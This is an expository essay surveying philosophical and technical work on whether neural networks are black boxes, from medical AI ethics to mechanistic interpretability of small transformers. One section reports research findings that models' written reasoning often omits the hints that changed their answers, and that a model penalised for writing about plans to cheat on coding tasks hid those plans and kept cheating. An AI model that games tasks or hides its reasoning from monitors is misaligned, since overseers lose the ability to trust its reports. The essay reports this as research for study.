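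Engineers do have to look inside a model, but they rarely need the individual weights. Zednik describes an experiment by Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues on networks that had learned to do sums with nested brackets, such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), reading from left to right. A network could finish each bracket before moving on, in which case it should hold the value −1 after reading the 3. Or it could keep a running total and flip signs where necessary, which gives 5 − 2 + 3 = 6 at the same point. Hupkes and colleagues trained a second network to read such values from the first one's internal activity, and on the whole the readings fitted the running total better. People can therefore understand something about how the network works, although nobody has explained what any single weight does.

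The philosopher Jordan Wadden wanted medicine to have a single definition of "black box" centred on patients. In *Demystifying a part of the Wild West of healthcare AI* (2021), he explains that authors were using the term without agreeing on what it covered, which he feared could harm patient care. He sorted the definitions he found into three groups. Some call a system a black box only if it is opaque to experts, so a system that a programmer understands does not count. Others call a system a black box if it is opaque to non-experts, such as clinicians and patients. The rest do not specify who must find the system opaque, and he found that they provide little guidance.

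*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes the definition he arrived at. There is a black box problem whenever the reasons for an AI system's decision are "not currently understandable" to the patient or to the people providing care because the system makes no sense "to either of these agents". The word "currently" means that a system can stop being a black box when somebody finds a way to explain it. The last clause seems to exclude a simple score that a vendor keeps secret, since the patient could understand it if they could see it.

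The wording does not settle the common case in which a cardiologist understands a risk score but her patient does not. If "either" means that both must fail to understand the score, it is not a black box, but it is one if the patient's failure to understand is enough. Although Wadden's emphasis on patient understanding favours the second reading, that reading would make many ordinary medical calculations black boxes. The first is easier to defend, because a doctor who understands the score can explain the reasons to her patient, which is a large part of what the patient needs.

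The cardiologist's case raises a general objection. If whether a model is a black box depends on the audience, then every model is a black box to someone, and even the bank's formula is one to some applicants. Calling a model a black box would then tell us nothing about it, and a bank could excuse an incomprehensible network by pointing out that some people can't understand logistic regression either.

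The objection works against anyone who uses the term without naming the audience, but it is less damaging once they do. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not to people, and this is a fact about chocolate as well as about dogs. Similarly, a statistician can understand the bank's formula but not a large network, and this is a fact about the two models as well as about her. Zednik also limits the number of audiences by defining them by their roles in the system. He deliberately ignores differences between individuals in the same role, so one confused applicant would not make a model opaque to applicants in general.

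A relative definition may have a more serious problem in the opposite direction, because under it a system can too easily stop being a black box. The teller in Zednik's example only needs to know what to type and which number to pass on. Once she has read the instructions, the system is transparent enough for her job, even if it is a network with a billion weights. This is close to Beisbart's worry that a process would stop being opaque to people who don't care about it. Zednik can reply that the teller's role, not her curiosity, determines what she needs to know. But somebody has to decide what the role includes. If the bank decides that applicants are owed only a yes or a no, its model will be transparent to them by definition. Audience-relative definitions therefore depend on a judgment about what each group is entitled to understand, and anyone who proposes one needs to defend that judgment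 separately.

### Models that write out their reasoning

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. They produce text one word or word fragment at a time, and each new piece depends on all the text before it, including these steps. The steps can therefore contribute to the answer, like figures that someone jots down during a long sum.

Suppose the bank replaced its formula with such a model. For the applicant with two missed payments, the model might write that these are a warning sign, that an income of 40 leaves little for unexpected expenses, and that the risk is therefore about 17%. The loan officer and the applicant can both read this, and it looks like the explanation people wanted from black boxes.

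The paragraph does not satisfy Lipton's tests. A reader can read it in a few seconds, but simulatability requires working through the calculations that produced the prediction, and a large model may perform billions of these for every word. The paragraph also does not make the weights more decomposable or explain how training set them. Nor does it meet Humphreys's requirement, because it could mention some of the relevant elements but hardly all of them.

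The text is more likely to make the model less of a black box under definitions in which opacity comes in degrees or depends on the audience. If the text is faithful, meaning that it gives the reasons that actually led to the answer, it makes the outcome easier to understand, which by Beisbart's standard makes the model less opaque. It could also answer the applicant's "why" question in Zednik's scheme, and a similarly faithful paragraph about a diagnosis could give a patient the understandable reasons that Wadden asks for.

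Experiments in 2025 suggest that a model's plain-language explanation of its answer can be plausible but wrong about the method, even when the answer is right. Researchers at Anthropic slipped hints about the correct answer into test questions and looked at cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint well under half the time, and otherwise usually gave some other route to the same answer. In separate work, Anthropic researchers examined a model's internal activity as it added two numbers. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying. Internally, one part of the calculation had estimated the total while another worked out the last digit.

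Other results from the same year were more encouraging. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment with hints that were harder to use, and found that the written reasoning then nearly always showed the model using them. A model can use an easy hint without writing anything down, but it may have to write out its steps when a hint takes several to use. On hard problems, the text is therefore more likely to be part of the calculation and to show something true about how the model reached its answer.

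Training can weaken this connection. OpenAI researchers found that when they penalized a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks, it learned to leave the plans out and often kept cheating. Training the model to make its reasoning look better had made the reasoning less informative. A bank that trained its model to write reassuring letters to applicants might have the same problem.

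Written reasoning is therefore useful evidence about a model, and better evidence on long, difficult problems than on quick judgments like the one about the loan. It does not make the model understandable, because a person still has to check whether the text is accurate. The bank could do part of this check without looking inside the model. If the text gives the applicant's low income as a reason for the estimate, the loan officer can enter a higher income, leave everything else the same and run the model several times to see whether the estimate falls.

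## The view that evidence of reliability matters more than understanding

A loan officer who enters a higher income and runs a model again learns something about how it behaves, even if she can't follow its calculations. Some philosophers think this kind of evidence is usually what people need. They argue that the label "black box" draws attention to a model's inner workings, when it matters more whether its results are reliable and what connects them to the world.

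### What scientists can ignore

Understanding a model is different from using it to understand something else. Many philosophers of science think simple models are better for understanding other things, which would make neural networks a strange choice for scientists. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that a model's complexity is not the main obstacle to this kind of understanding.

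She starts with details that scientists already ignore. A computer can work out 7! (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) by keeping a running product and a counter. It can also treat 7! as 7 × 6!, 6! as 6 × 5!, and so on down to 1, and only then multiply. The two programs work differently, but a climate scientist whose model uses factorials doesn't need to know which one it runs.

Sullivan makes the same point about Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which Schelling first ran with two types of coin on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other type, it moves to the nearest empty square. This repeats until no more coins move. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin stays where it is when only 30% of its neighbours match it. One can learn this without following the path of any particular coin.

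Schelling's model shows how segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. Using it to explain segregation in a real city requires evidence that people there move for such reasons. Schelling had no such evidence at first, and later studies supplied a limited amount. Sullivan calls this kind of gap link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is used to study. A complete record of how the coins moved in Schelling's model would not reduce link uncertainty, because it would not show why real people move.

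Link uncertainty also differs from the statistical uncertainty in the bank's formula. With ten times as many loan records, the bank could estimate the 0.8 more precisely and still not know whether missed payments lead to default or whether something else, such as illness, causes both.

Sullivan accepts that a model could explain very little if people knew only its inputs and outputs. She thinks neural networks are less opaque than that, because their designers choose the architecture and training procedure and can use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output.

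### Three networks that are equally opaque

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles, and its makers claimed it was better than dermatologists at recognizing melanoma. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the link is well supported, and the network can help a doctor explain why a patient needs a biopsy.

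Deep Patient, a network from Mount Sinai in New York, predicts 78 medical conditions from health records. Its makers trained it on more than 700,000 patients and reported a 15% gain in accuracy. It did well on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict, but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its makers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so a test on someone's record is weak evidence that they will develop it. The network seems to rely partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. Researchers can use it to form medical hypotheses, but they can't yet use it to explain why a patient becomes ill.

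The third network learned to guess sexual orientation from the dating-site photographs of white Americans. Given five pictures each of a gay person and a straight person, it told which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and facial features. But they admitted that the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. Sullivan adds that much of the existing research counts against the theory. Despite its accuracy, the network doesn't help anyone understand the causes of sexual orientation.

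Sullivan concludes that people can learn more from some of these networks than from others because of differences in the evidence for the link, not differences in opacity. Her comparison shows that an accurate model can fail to explain anything for reasons unrelated to its complexity, but it is less convincing on whether opacity is harmless. What dermatologists know about moles supports the melanoma network only if the network actually uses the mole's appearance. Sullivan mentions a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. To rule out a similar problem, researchers need to find out what the network responds to, and the saliency maps she recommends for this partly reveal how it works. Reducing link uncertainty will therefore sometimes require reducing opacity too.

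### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, argue that people can be justified in believing a computation's result without surveying every step. If surveying every step were necessary, and if Humphreys is right that most computational processes are essentially opaque, scientists would have no good reason to believe most simulation results. Durán and Formanek base their view, computational reliabilism, on process reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. People trust their eyesight in this way without knowing how the retina works. In computational reliabilism the process is a computation, and researchers may believe its results if it gives trustworthy ones most of the time.

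Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for this:

- Verification and validation. Verification usually means checking that a program does its calculations correctly, and validation means comparing the results with the world.
- Robustness analysis, which looks at whether a result survives changes in the assumptions or the model.
- The history of successes and failures with the method.
- Expert knowledge.

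*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) gives a broader list of the evidence for reliability in algorithms generally, including formal methods, algorithmic metrics, the competence of experts and the surrounding research culture. Durán calls the theory externalist because the justification comes from outside the algorithm.

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a large neural network. It could gather evidence of the network's reliability without interpreting any of the weights. It could test the network on old loans left out of the training data, and retrain it from different random starting weights to see whether the predictions change much. It could also find out how similar networks have done at other banks, and have experienced loan officers review a sample of decisions.

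Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine and argue that transparency cannot replace it. Researchers typically try to make a skin-cancer network transparent by building a second program that displays how the network uses the size, shape and colour of a mole. Durán and Jongsma say this only moves the problem, because the second program might ignore variables that matter and users have no more insight into it than into the network. They are right that a persuasive heatmap proves little by itself. Their argument is weaker against models that are readable from the start, such as the bank's formula, which does not need a second program to explain it.

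A more serious difficulty for reliabilism is that a test shows reliability only for the kinds of cases it includes. The melanoma network's makers trained it mostly on images of white skin, and it is unreliable on other skin tones. A good average can hide a failure like this. If the bank's network is right about 98% of 10,000 applicants, it could still be wrong about all 200 farmers among them. The bank can test farmers separately if somebody thinks to do so, but nobody will think of every group. If the model were readable, an analyst might notice before any farmer applies that it treats seasonal income badly.

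Humphreys raised a related objection about rare but serious errors. A face-recognition system might nearly always identify the right suspect, but he thought wrongly identifying one innocent person could be reason enough to stop calling it reliable. Reliabilists can answer by giving more weight to harmful errors, but they then have to decide how much harm is acceptable, and they can't determine that from accuracy figures.

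### Opaque methods in black hole imaging

Doboszewski and Elder examine these questions in a field where results are very hard to check. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to image two black holes, M87\* in a distant galaxy and Sagittarius A\* in our own. The data are sparse and noisy, so many different images fit them, and algorithms have to fill the gaps. The work is also slow. An image of M87\* published in 2024 came from data collected in 2018. Machine learning could speed this up, although the collaboration has not yet used it in its official imaging papers.

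Doboszewski and Elder discuss three machine learning methods. R2D2, which its developers built for a different radio telescope array, uses a series of deep neural networks, each of which improves the image from the one before. Scientists can look at the intermediate images, but each network remains opaque. α-DPI estimates features such as the diameter of the bright ring around a black hole. A neural network generates possible values, and a statistical step checks how well they fit the telescope data. The network makes this method opaque too.

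PRIMO has no deep network, so Doboszewski and Elder consider it less opaque, at least in the sense of Creel's that concerns how the code carries out the algorithm. It starts with 30,720 simulated snapshots of black holes, extracts their basic components, and looks for the combination that best fits the data. But its results depend on the simulations that produced the snapshots.

For opaque methods in general, they propose these conditions:

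- The training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- Researchers should keep track of any bias that their choices introduce.
- They should test the method in a domain they have already explored by other means.
- The results should agree with those of independent methods.

Repeated observations of a familiar black hole at a familiar resolution can meet the requirement to test in a known domain. At higher resolutions there are no established results to test against, so agreement with independent methods is essential.

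An example from cosmology shows why varied training data matters. Researchers trained networks to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy, and the estimates were accurate to about 10%. But networks trained on one family of simulations failed on galaxies from another, and the failure was hard to explain because the networks were opaque.

A search for asteroids in the Hubble telescope's archive went better. Volunteers had marked 1,488 asteroid trails in the images, and a network trained on their work found 2,487 more candidates, of which scientists confirmed 1,701. Doboszewski and Elder consider this a trustworthy use of an opaque method. But the scientists confirmed only 68% of the candidates, so the whole procedure deserved more trust than the network alone. The procedure also depended on people who could recognize asteroid trails.

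Scientists who don't understand a method can still compare its results with those of other methods, which can help them tell a real feature from an artefact, something the method itself has created. When the Event Horizon Telescope team used several imaging methods, the results strongly supported a ring, but the positions of the bright spots on it varied with the method and its settings. The team therefore treated those positions as artefacts.

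This works only if the methods are independent. PRIMO's image of M87\* depends on an assumed mass for the black hole, which came partly from the team's earlier analysis of the same data, so agreement between the two images is weaker evidence than it might seem. PRIMO also produced a sharper image than the telescope's resolution allows. Doboszewski and Elder would not rely on the extra detail, because no other method can check it.

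They worry most about the opacity of the physical simulations, which model hot plasma moving in the strong gravity around a black hole. Scientists on the project compared simulations of Sagittarius A\* with eleven observational constraints, including its size, brightness and variability. None of the standard models satisfied all eleven. Six less conventional ones seemed to, but each failed at least one constraint when the scientists ran it for longer. The scientists could not tell whether the physics was incomplete, a measurement was wrong, or the problem was numerical.

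That analysis used no machine learning. Doboszewski and Elder call the simulations opaque because scientists can't determine which of their features account for their successes and failures. M87\* is less of a problem, since a clear class of simulations reproduces its properties. But if someone used PRIMO on Sagittarius A\*, the results could reflect whatever is wrong with the simulations PRIMO was trained on.

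The simulations also show that, although evidence of reliability can reveal that a method has failed, scientists may need to understand the method to know what to change. Doboszewski and Elder acknowledge that opacity could also have been a barrier in the asteroid search if the network had been prone to errors and someone had needed to find their source.

They also consider astronomy an easier case than medicine or criminal justice, because a biased picture of a black hole is unlikely to seriously harm anyone. A defendant may have a right to know the reasons for a decision, even if the method used to make it is reliable.

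### What patients are owed

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often cannot explain why their treatments work. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (Chan, 2023) gives London's two main examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilize patients' moods for decades, and researchers still can't explain why it works. If evidence that a drug works is enough to justify prescribing it, evidence that a diagnostic network is accurate might be enough to justify using it.

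Chan rejects the comparison because a doctor who prescribes lithium knows why she chose it, even if she doesn't know how it works. Her patient has unstable moods, and she can look up who took part in the trials and how often the treatment succeeded. With a black-box recommendation, she might know only the estimated chance of success, and not which facts about her patient affected the recommendation.

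Chan bases his argument on the American Medical Association's code of ethics, which gives patients a right to have their questions answered. An explanation can help a patient accept an upsetting diagnosis, choose between treatments, or keep taking a drug despite its side effects. Chan would still allow black boxes when the doctor can confirm the answer independently, as a writer does with a spellchecker, or when the patient is so ill that there is little to lose.

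His objection is strongest when a network recommends a treatment that no trial has tested for the patient's condition. It is weaker if researchers have tested the network itself in a clinical trial. The doctor could then tell her patient who took part and how often the network was right, much as she could with lithium, although she still couldn't say what in the patient's scan had led to the diagnosis. Some patients would reasonably accept not knowing this if the network made diagnosis much more accurate. Chan already accepts this kind of trade-off in his exception for desperate cases.

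Durán and Jongsma call reliability "necessary but not sufficient" for justifying action, since doctors also have to deliberate about what is desirable for the patient. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), doubts that interpretability is the right goal. She argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else. Hatherley and colleagues list three problems she identifies behind the demand for it: justifying a decision to accept an output, detecting discrimination, and resolving disagreements between doctors and AI systems.

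These problems may have other solutions. A good track record can justify relying on an output, and a bank can look for discrimination by comparing refusals and defaults across groups. Disagreements are harder to resolve this way. If a dermatologist thinks a mole is harmless and the network classifies it as melanoma, their track records show which is right more often, but not whether one of them has picked up something the other missed. Some patients also want reasons for their own sake, and no substitute will satisfy them. The disputes over what counts as understanding a model support Krishnan's charge of vagueness, although Lipton's test of simulatability is fairly precise.

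Post-hoc explanations, such as saliency maps, are accounts of a model's behaviour computed after training, usually by approximation. They seem to offer reasons without a loss of accuracy, but Rudin objects that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. Researchers have also found that some of these methods give reassuring explanations even for untrained networks.

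Hatherley and colleagues reply that an inexact explanation can still be useful. They cite a study in which radiologists using an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they could also see saliency maps. The radiologists became better at judging when to follow or overrule the system. In other studies, explanations made people rely on AI too much or perform worse overall. Hatherley and colleagues think doctors can reduce this risk by judging the case themselves before they see the system's answer. They also point out that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their conclusions, and people rely on them anyway.

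Under this defence, an explanation is good if people who use it make fewer mistakes, which is much like the standard reliabilists apply to networks. Fewer mistakes are a good reason to show a radiologist a saliency map, but a less satisfactory answer to a person who is owed reasons. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a manager who rejects a proposal and blames the budget, when he is really worried about how the change would affect his own role. The budget may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but finding the money would not change his decision. Similarly, an applicant who is told that her income was too low might spend a year raising it, only for the bank to refuse her again because the network's prediction had depended on something else.

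## How architecture, parameters and training data make a model opaque

The applicant who spent a year raising her income needed to know what the network's prediction depended on. The bank's engineers might not have known either, even with access to every weight. People attribute this opacity to several features of neural networks, and in 2023 the computer scientist Anders Søgaard tried to find out which of them are responsible.

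Søgaard separates two kinds of opacity. A model has inference opacity if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, its inputs produce its outputs. It has training opacity if they cannot say how the training data produced its parameters. Similarly, a doctor can explain a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the X-ray or by saying that earlier patients with the same symptoms turned out to have cancer.

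He considers five properties that most neural networks share:

- Size. They have a very large number of parameters.
- Continuity. They calculate with numbers that can take any value, where a rule list works with yes or no.
- Nonlinearity. A change in an input need not have a fixed effect on the output.
- Instrumentality. Nobody has assigned a meaning to the individual parameters.
- Incrementality. Training adjusts the parameters after each small batch of cases.

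Søgaard tests each of these properties by adding it to a small model that people can read and checking whether the model becomes opaque. If it does, that property is enough to cause opacity by itself. Removing a property from a network would show little, because a network with two sources of opacity stays opaque when it loses one.

### Adding one property at a time

One of his readable models is naive Bayes, a classifier that treats each input as a separate piece of evidence. To sort film reviews, it records how often each word appears in positive and in negative reviews, then combines these figures for all the words in a new review. If a 50-word review contains four words that count in its favour and two that count against it, anyone can see why the model classifies it as positive. As reviews get longer, the relevant words become too many to hold in short-term memory, and being told that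 some outweigh the others no longer helps. A decision tree with a million nested questions is just as hard to take in, so size alone is enough to cause inference opacity.

A model can have many parameters without its training being opaque. In a naive Bayes model, for example, each parameter is a simple statistic, such as the share of positive reviews that contain the word "dull", and anyone who has the reviews can recalculate it.

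Size also makes it hard to tell whether two networks are the same. The toy loan network has ten units in its middle layer, which can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Reordering the units along with their weights changes the list of parameters but doesn't change any prediction.

For nonlinearity, Søgaard uses a tree that sorts coloured blocks. If the block is red, the tree answers 1 for a cylinder and 0 for a box. If the block is blue, it answers 0 for a cylinder and 1 for a box. No linear formula can do this. Let *red* be 1 for a red block and 0 for a blue one, let *cylinder* be 1 for a cylinder and 0 for a box, and suppose that this score is positive when the tree answers 1 and negative when it answers 0:

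score = a + b × red + c × cylinder

The red cylinder requires a + b + c to be positive and the blue box requires a to be positive, so their sum, 2a + b + c, must be positive. But the red box requires a + b to be negative and the blue cylinder requires a + c to be negative, so the same sum must also be negative, which is a contradiction. The tree is nonlinear but simple enough for a child to use.

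The nonlinear steps inside a network are often no harder to follow than the linear ones. Many work like a simple income tax, in which a different rate applies above a threshold. Søgaard gives an example with two steps. The first multiplies any number above 30 by 3 and adds 4, and the second multiplies any result above 15 by 4 and adds 3. Together, they leave numbers up to 15 unchanged, turn numbers above 15 and up to 30 into 4x + 3, and turn larger numbers into 12x + 19. Most people could not follow a chain of a thousand such steps, but Søgaard attributes that to the chain's length, which is a matter of size.

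Continuous values are easier to rule out as a cause of opacity, because people can read small naive Bayes models, which calculate with probabilities. The bank's three-parameter formula, which accepts any income, is also readable.

Søgaard's argument about instrumentality is weaker. A unit in the middle of a network combines several inputs into a quantity that has no name. He compares this quantity to mass, which is volume times density, and notes that a decision tree that splits on mass is not opaque. But people already have a concept of mass, and they have none for 0.3 times missed payments minus 0.7 times income. His clustering example is better. A clustering program sorts a shop's customers into groups nobody had thought of, yet people can usually describe a group by looking at who is in it.

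Incrementality has no effect on inference opacity. Søgaard imagines one network that reaches certain weights after long training and another that starts with the same weights by chance, which is extremely unlikely but possible. The two networks would be equally easy or hard to read, even though only one was trained.

Training opacity is another matter, because the order of the cases can change the result. Consider a perceptron, an early type of neural network with a single layer. In this invented example, it scores loan applicants as follows, with both inputs measured relative to the average applicant:

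score = w₁ × missed payments + w₂ × debts

The perceptron predicts a default if the score is above zero. Training starts with both weights at zero and goes through the old loans one at a time. Each time the perceptron misses a default, training adds that borrower's two figures to the weights. Borrower A has the figures (2, 1), borrower B has (1, 2), and both defaulted. If A comes first, the weights become (2, 1). B then gets a score of 4, which is correct, and training stops. If B comes first, the weights end up as (1, 2). For a new applicant with the figures (1, −1), the first perceptron gives a score of 1 and predicts a default, while the second gives −1 and predicts that she will pay.

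It is easy to reconstruct what happened in training with two loans, but hard with a million loans in a random order that nobody saved. Søgaard therefore counts even a network with two parameters as training-opaque. He makes an exception for incremental methods that guarantee the same result in any order, such as ID5R, an algorithm for growing decision trees.

| Property added to a small readable model | Enough for inference opacity? | Enough for training opacity? |
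|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality | No | No |
| Incrementality | No | Yes, unless the order of the data cannot affect the result |

### What the test takes for granted

To use this test, a person must already know that the starting model is readable and be able to tell when the altered one is not. Søgaard mostly relies on what other researchers say about a type of model, or on what seems obvious, and these judgments conflict. He notes that researchers often call random forests transparent, while Breiman gave them an F for interpretability.

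Verdicts about opacity often ignore the particular model. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) rate the interpretability of model types from 1 to 5, giving neural networks 1, decision trees 4 and linear regression 5. A network with two weights therefore rates as less interpretable than a linear model with 500 engineered features. Wetzel and colleagues accept that opacity varies with the observer, and suggest that a model's complexity may be a separate issue from its opacity.

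People's judgments of transparency may also be a circular test of whether size makes models opaque, because people who call a small tree readable may only be reacting to its size. An experiment could avoid this by measuring how well people predict or explain a model's outputs as the model gets larger, instead of asking them whether it seems transparent.

Two entries in the table also need qualification. Size is enough for inference opacity only because the definition requires an explanation "in general". In a balanced decision tree with a million endpoints, it takes about 20 questions to reach any one of them, so a loan officer could explain each refusal fairly easily. But she could not explain how the tree treats applicants as a whole. Creel made this complaint about trees that people can follow for only one input.

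Incrementality alone may not make training opaque, despite what the table suggests. The perceptron above learns incrementally, and the order of the loans affects the result, but nobody would call its training opaque. It becomes opaque if there are a great many loans or if nobody recorded their order. The first is again a problem of size, here the size of the training history, and the second is a lack of access that engineers could prevent by saving the order.

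### Small networks that are hard to read

Søgaard then proposes the bold hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque. He had found no counterexample in the literature. Networks that learn modular addition are a good test because their task is very simple and researchers have studied them for years.

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to do this. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on their work, used single-layer transformers and a clock of 113 numbers, which has only 12,769 possible pairs to add.

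The networks had not learned to add and then subtract 113 when necessary. They turned addition into rotation. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full circle and another 60 degrees, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. The network finds the combined angle from the sines and cosines of the separate angles, using identities from school trigonometry such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. For two numbers *a* and *b*, each possible answer *c* then gets a score that works roughly like this:

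score = cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The score is highest, at 1, when *c* is the right answer. The frequency *k* sets how far round the circle each step goes. If *k* is 1, the number next to the right answer scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer itself. If *k* is 30, that neighbour scores about −0.1, but some other wrong answers come close to 1. The networks therefore add up the scores for several frequencies, and only the right answer scores high at all of them. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies in their transformers.

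Nanda and colleagues checked this account by examining the network's weights and internal activity, and by deleting parts of the calculation to see what happened. The account also helped them explain grokking, in which a network that has only memorized its training cases suddenly starts to get new ones right, long afterward. They found that the change was less sudden than it looked. The network first memorized the sums, then gradually built the rotation method alongside the memorized answers, and finally removed those answers.

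They describe the algorithm as fully reverse engineered, but later papers still found things to explain. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) considered it challenging to understand fully how transformers do modular addition, particularly in theory. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) asks exactly how a two-layer network uses these waves to get the right answer, and why training finds them so reliably from random starting weights. Other modular operations can be harder to analyse because not all of them have a known exact algorithm to look for, as *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out.

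If "small" means small by the standards of modern networks, the hypothesis is false, because experts could not understand these small models by looking at them. Søgaard could reply that a network with thousands of weights is not small, since nobody can hold that many numbers in mind. That would save the hypothesis but make it less interesting, because "small" would then mean something close to "small enough to understand".

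The decoded networks raise another problem for his view. They had just as many weights after Nanda and colleagues explained them as before. The explanation helped because it gave a short description of what the weights were doing together. How hard a network is to understand seems to depend on whether such a description exists and how hard it is to find, as well as on the number of parameters.

### Large networks with few connections

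A bigger network is not necessarily harder to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a related test at OpenAI, in which researchers trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network, and fewer of them as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit in such a network connects to only a few others, so it has less opportunity to take part in many jobs at once.

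To see whether this helped, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activity. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

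The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. Near the start of the network, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head, which copies information from one place in the text to another, uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The model then produces the matching closing mark. The researchers worked out by hand each circuit they studied, which took roughly a day per circuit.

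Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that this method would fail on long lists, which dilute the average, and it did. Long lists also caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a mistake nobody had noticed is better evidence of understanding than explaining only what people already knew.

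When Gao and colleagues made a network larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became better at predicting code and its circuits became smaller. The network became easier to interpret, apparently because its connections were spread more thinly. A parameter count doesn't measure that spread, even if it includes only nonzero weights, as Søgaard could argue it should.

The sparse models, however, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. The researchers could not scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. The tasks were also very simple, and the researchers acknowledge that more capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

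A small circuit may also be misleading. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not reflect what the models compute. This is possible because the search looks for any small part that can do the task while the rest of the network is held constant, and the complete network might do the task differently.

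Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid choosing tasks in advance. They delete a single weight, see where in a large body of text the model's predictions change, and have a language model propose a simple rule for those places. Then they put the weight back only where the rule applies:

recovery = 1 − (error with the weight put back where the rule applies − normal error) / (error without the weight − normal error)

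Suppose deleting a weight raises the model's error by 10 units. If restoring the weight only at the places in the text that a rule picks out leaves the error 1 unit above normal, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. To pass, a rule must recover at least 75% of the effect while applying to no more than half of the text, and the opposite rule, which picks out all the other places, must recover no more than 25%. The researchers then repeat the test on ten new samples of text. In OpenAI's sparse model, one weight mattered at the words "import" and "from", which Python programmers use to load other code.

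About 15% of the nonzero weights in that model passed reliably. The other 85% had no reliable rule, even though the model is one of the most readable transformers available. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model, only 0.4% passed. These pass rates could be too low, since the rules can refer only to nearby words and would miss a weight that responds to, say, mentions of people. They are also easy to overrate because, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress, a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes.

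To understand large dense models, researchers usually have to translate them into something simpler. For example, a sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes the model's activity using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. This translation may not always be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that many of a language model's ordinary units already give as sparse a description as these features do, and used the units to trace circuits directly.

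Translation can also be incomplete or wrong. Gao and colleagues note that the circuit-tracing method published by Ameisen and colleagues in 2025 works on production models but does not fully explain their attention heads and gives clean results only for one prompt at a time. The method relies on cross-layer transcoders, networks that stand in for parts of the original. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes an experiment on a toy model whose workings the researchers knew. The transcoders could replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same outputs. Similarly, a loan model might use missed payments to estimate financial strain, then use strain to estimate the risk of default. The translation could make the same predictions but wrongly show missed payments leading straight to default.

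Researchers have made some progress on linking sparse models to dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a small dense one, with a translation between them at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a piece of text and translated this change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. Researchers still lack a complete account of a large model, but they can now explain parts of some calculations and test whether the explanations hold.

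### What makes learning hard to follow

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) study the training process rather than the finished model. Their term "learning opacity" is broader than Søgaard's "training opacity". It means that people do not understand how the weights change during training or why training behaves as it does, for example why it is fast or slow, or why grokking happens. Even engineers with the code, the data and a record of every weight can lack this understanding.

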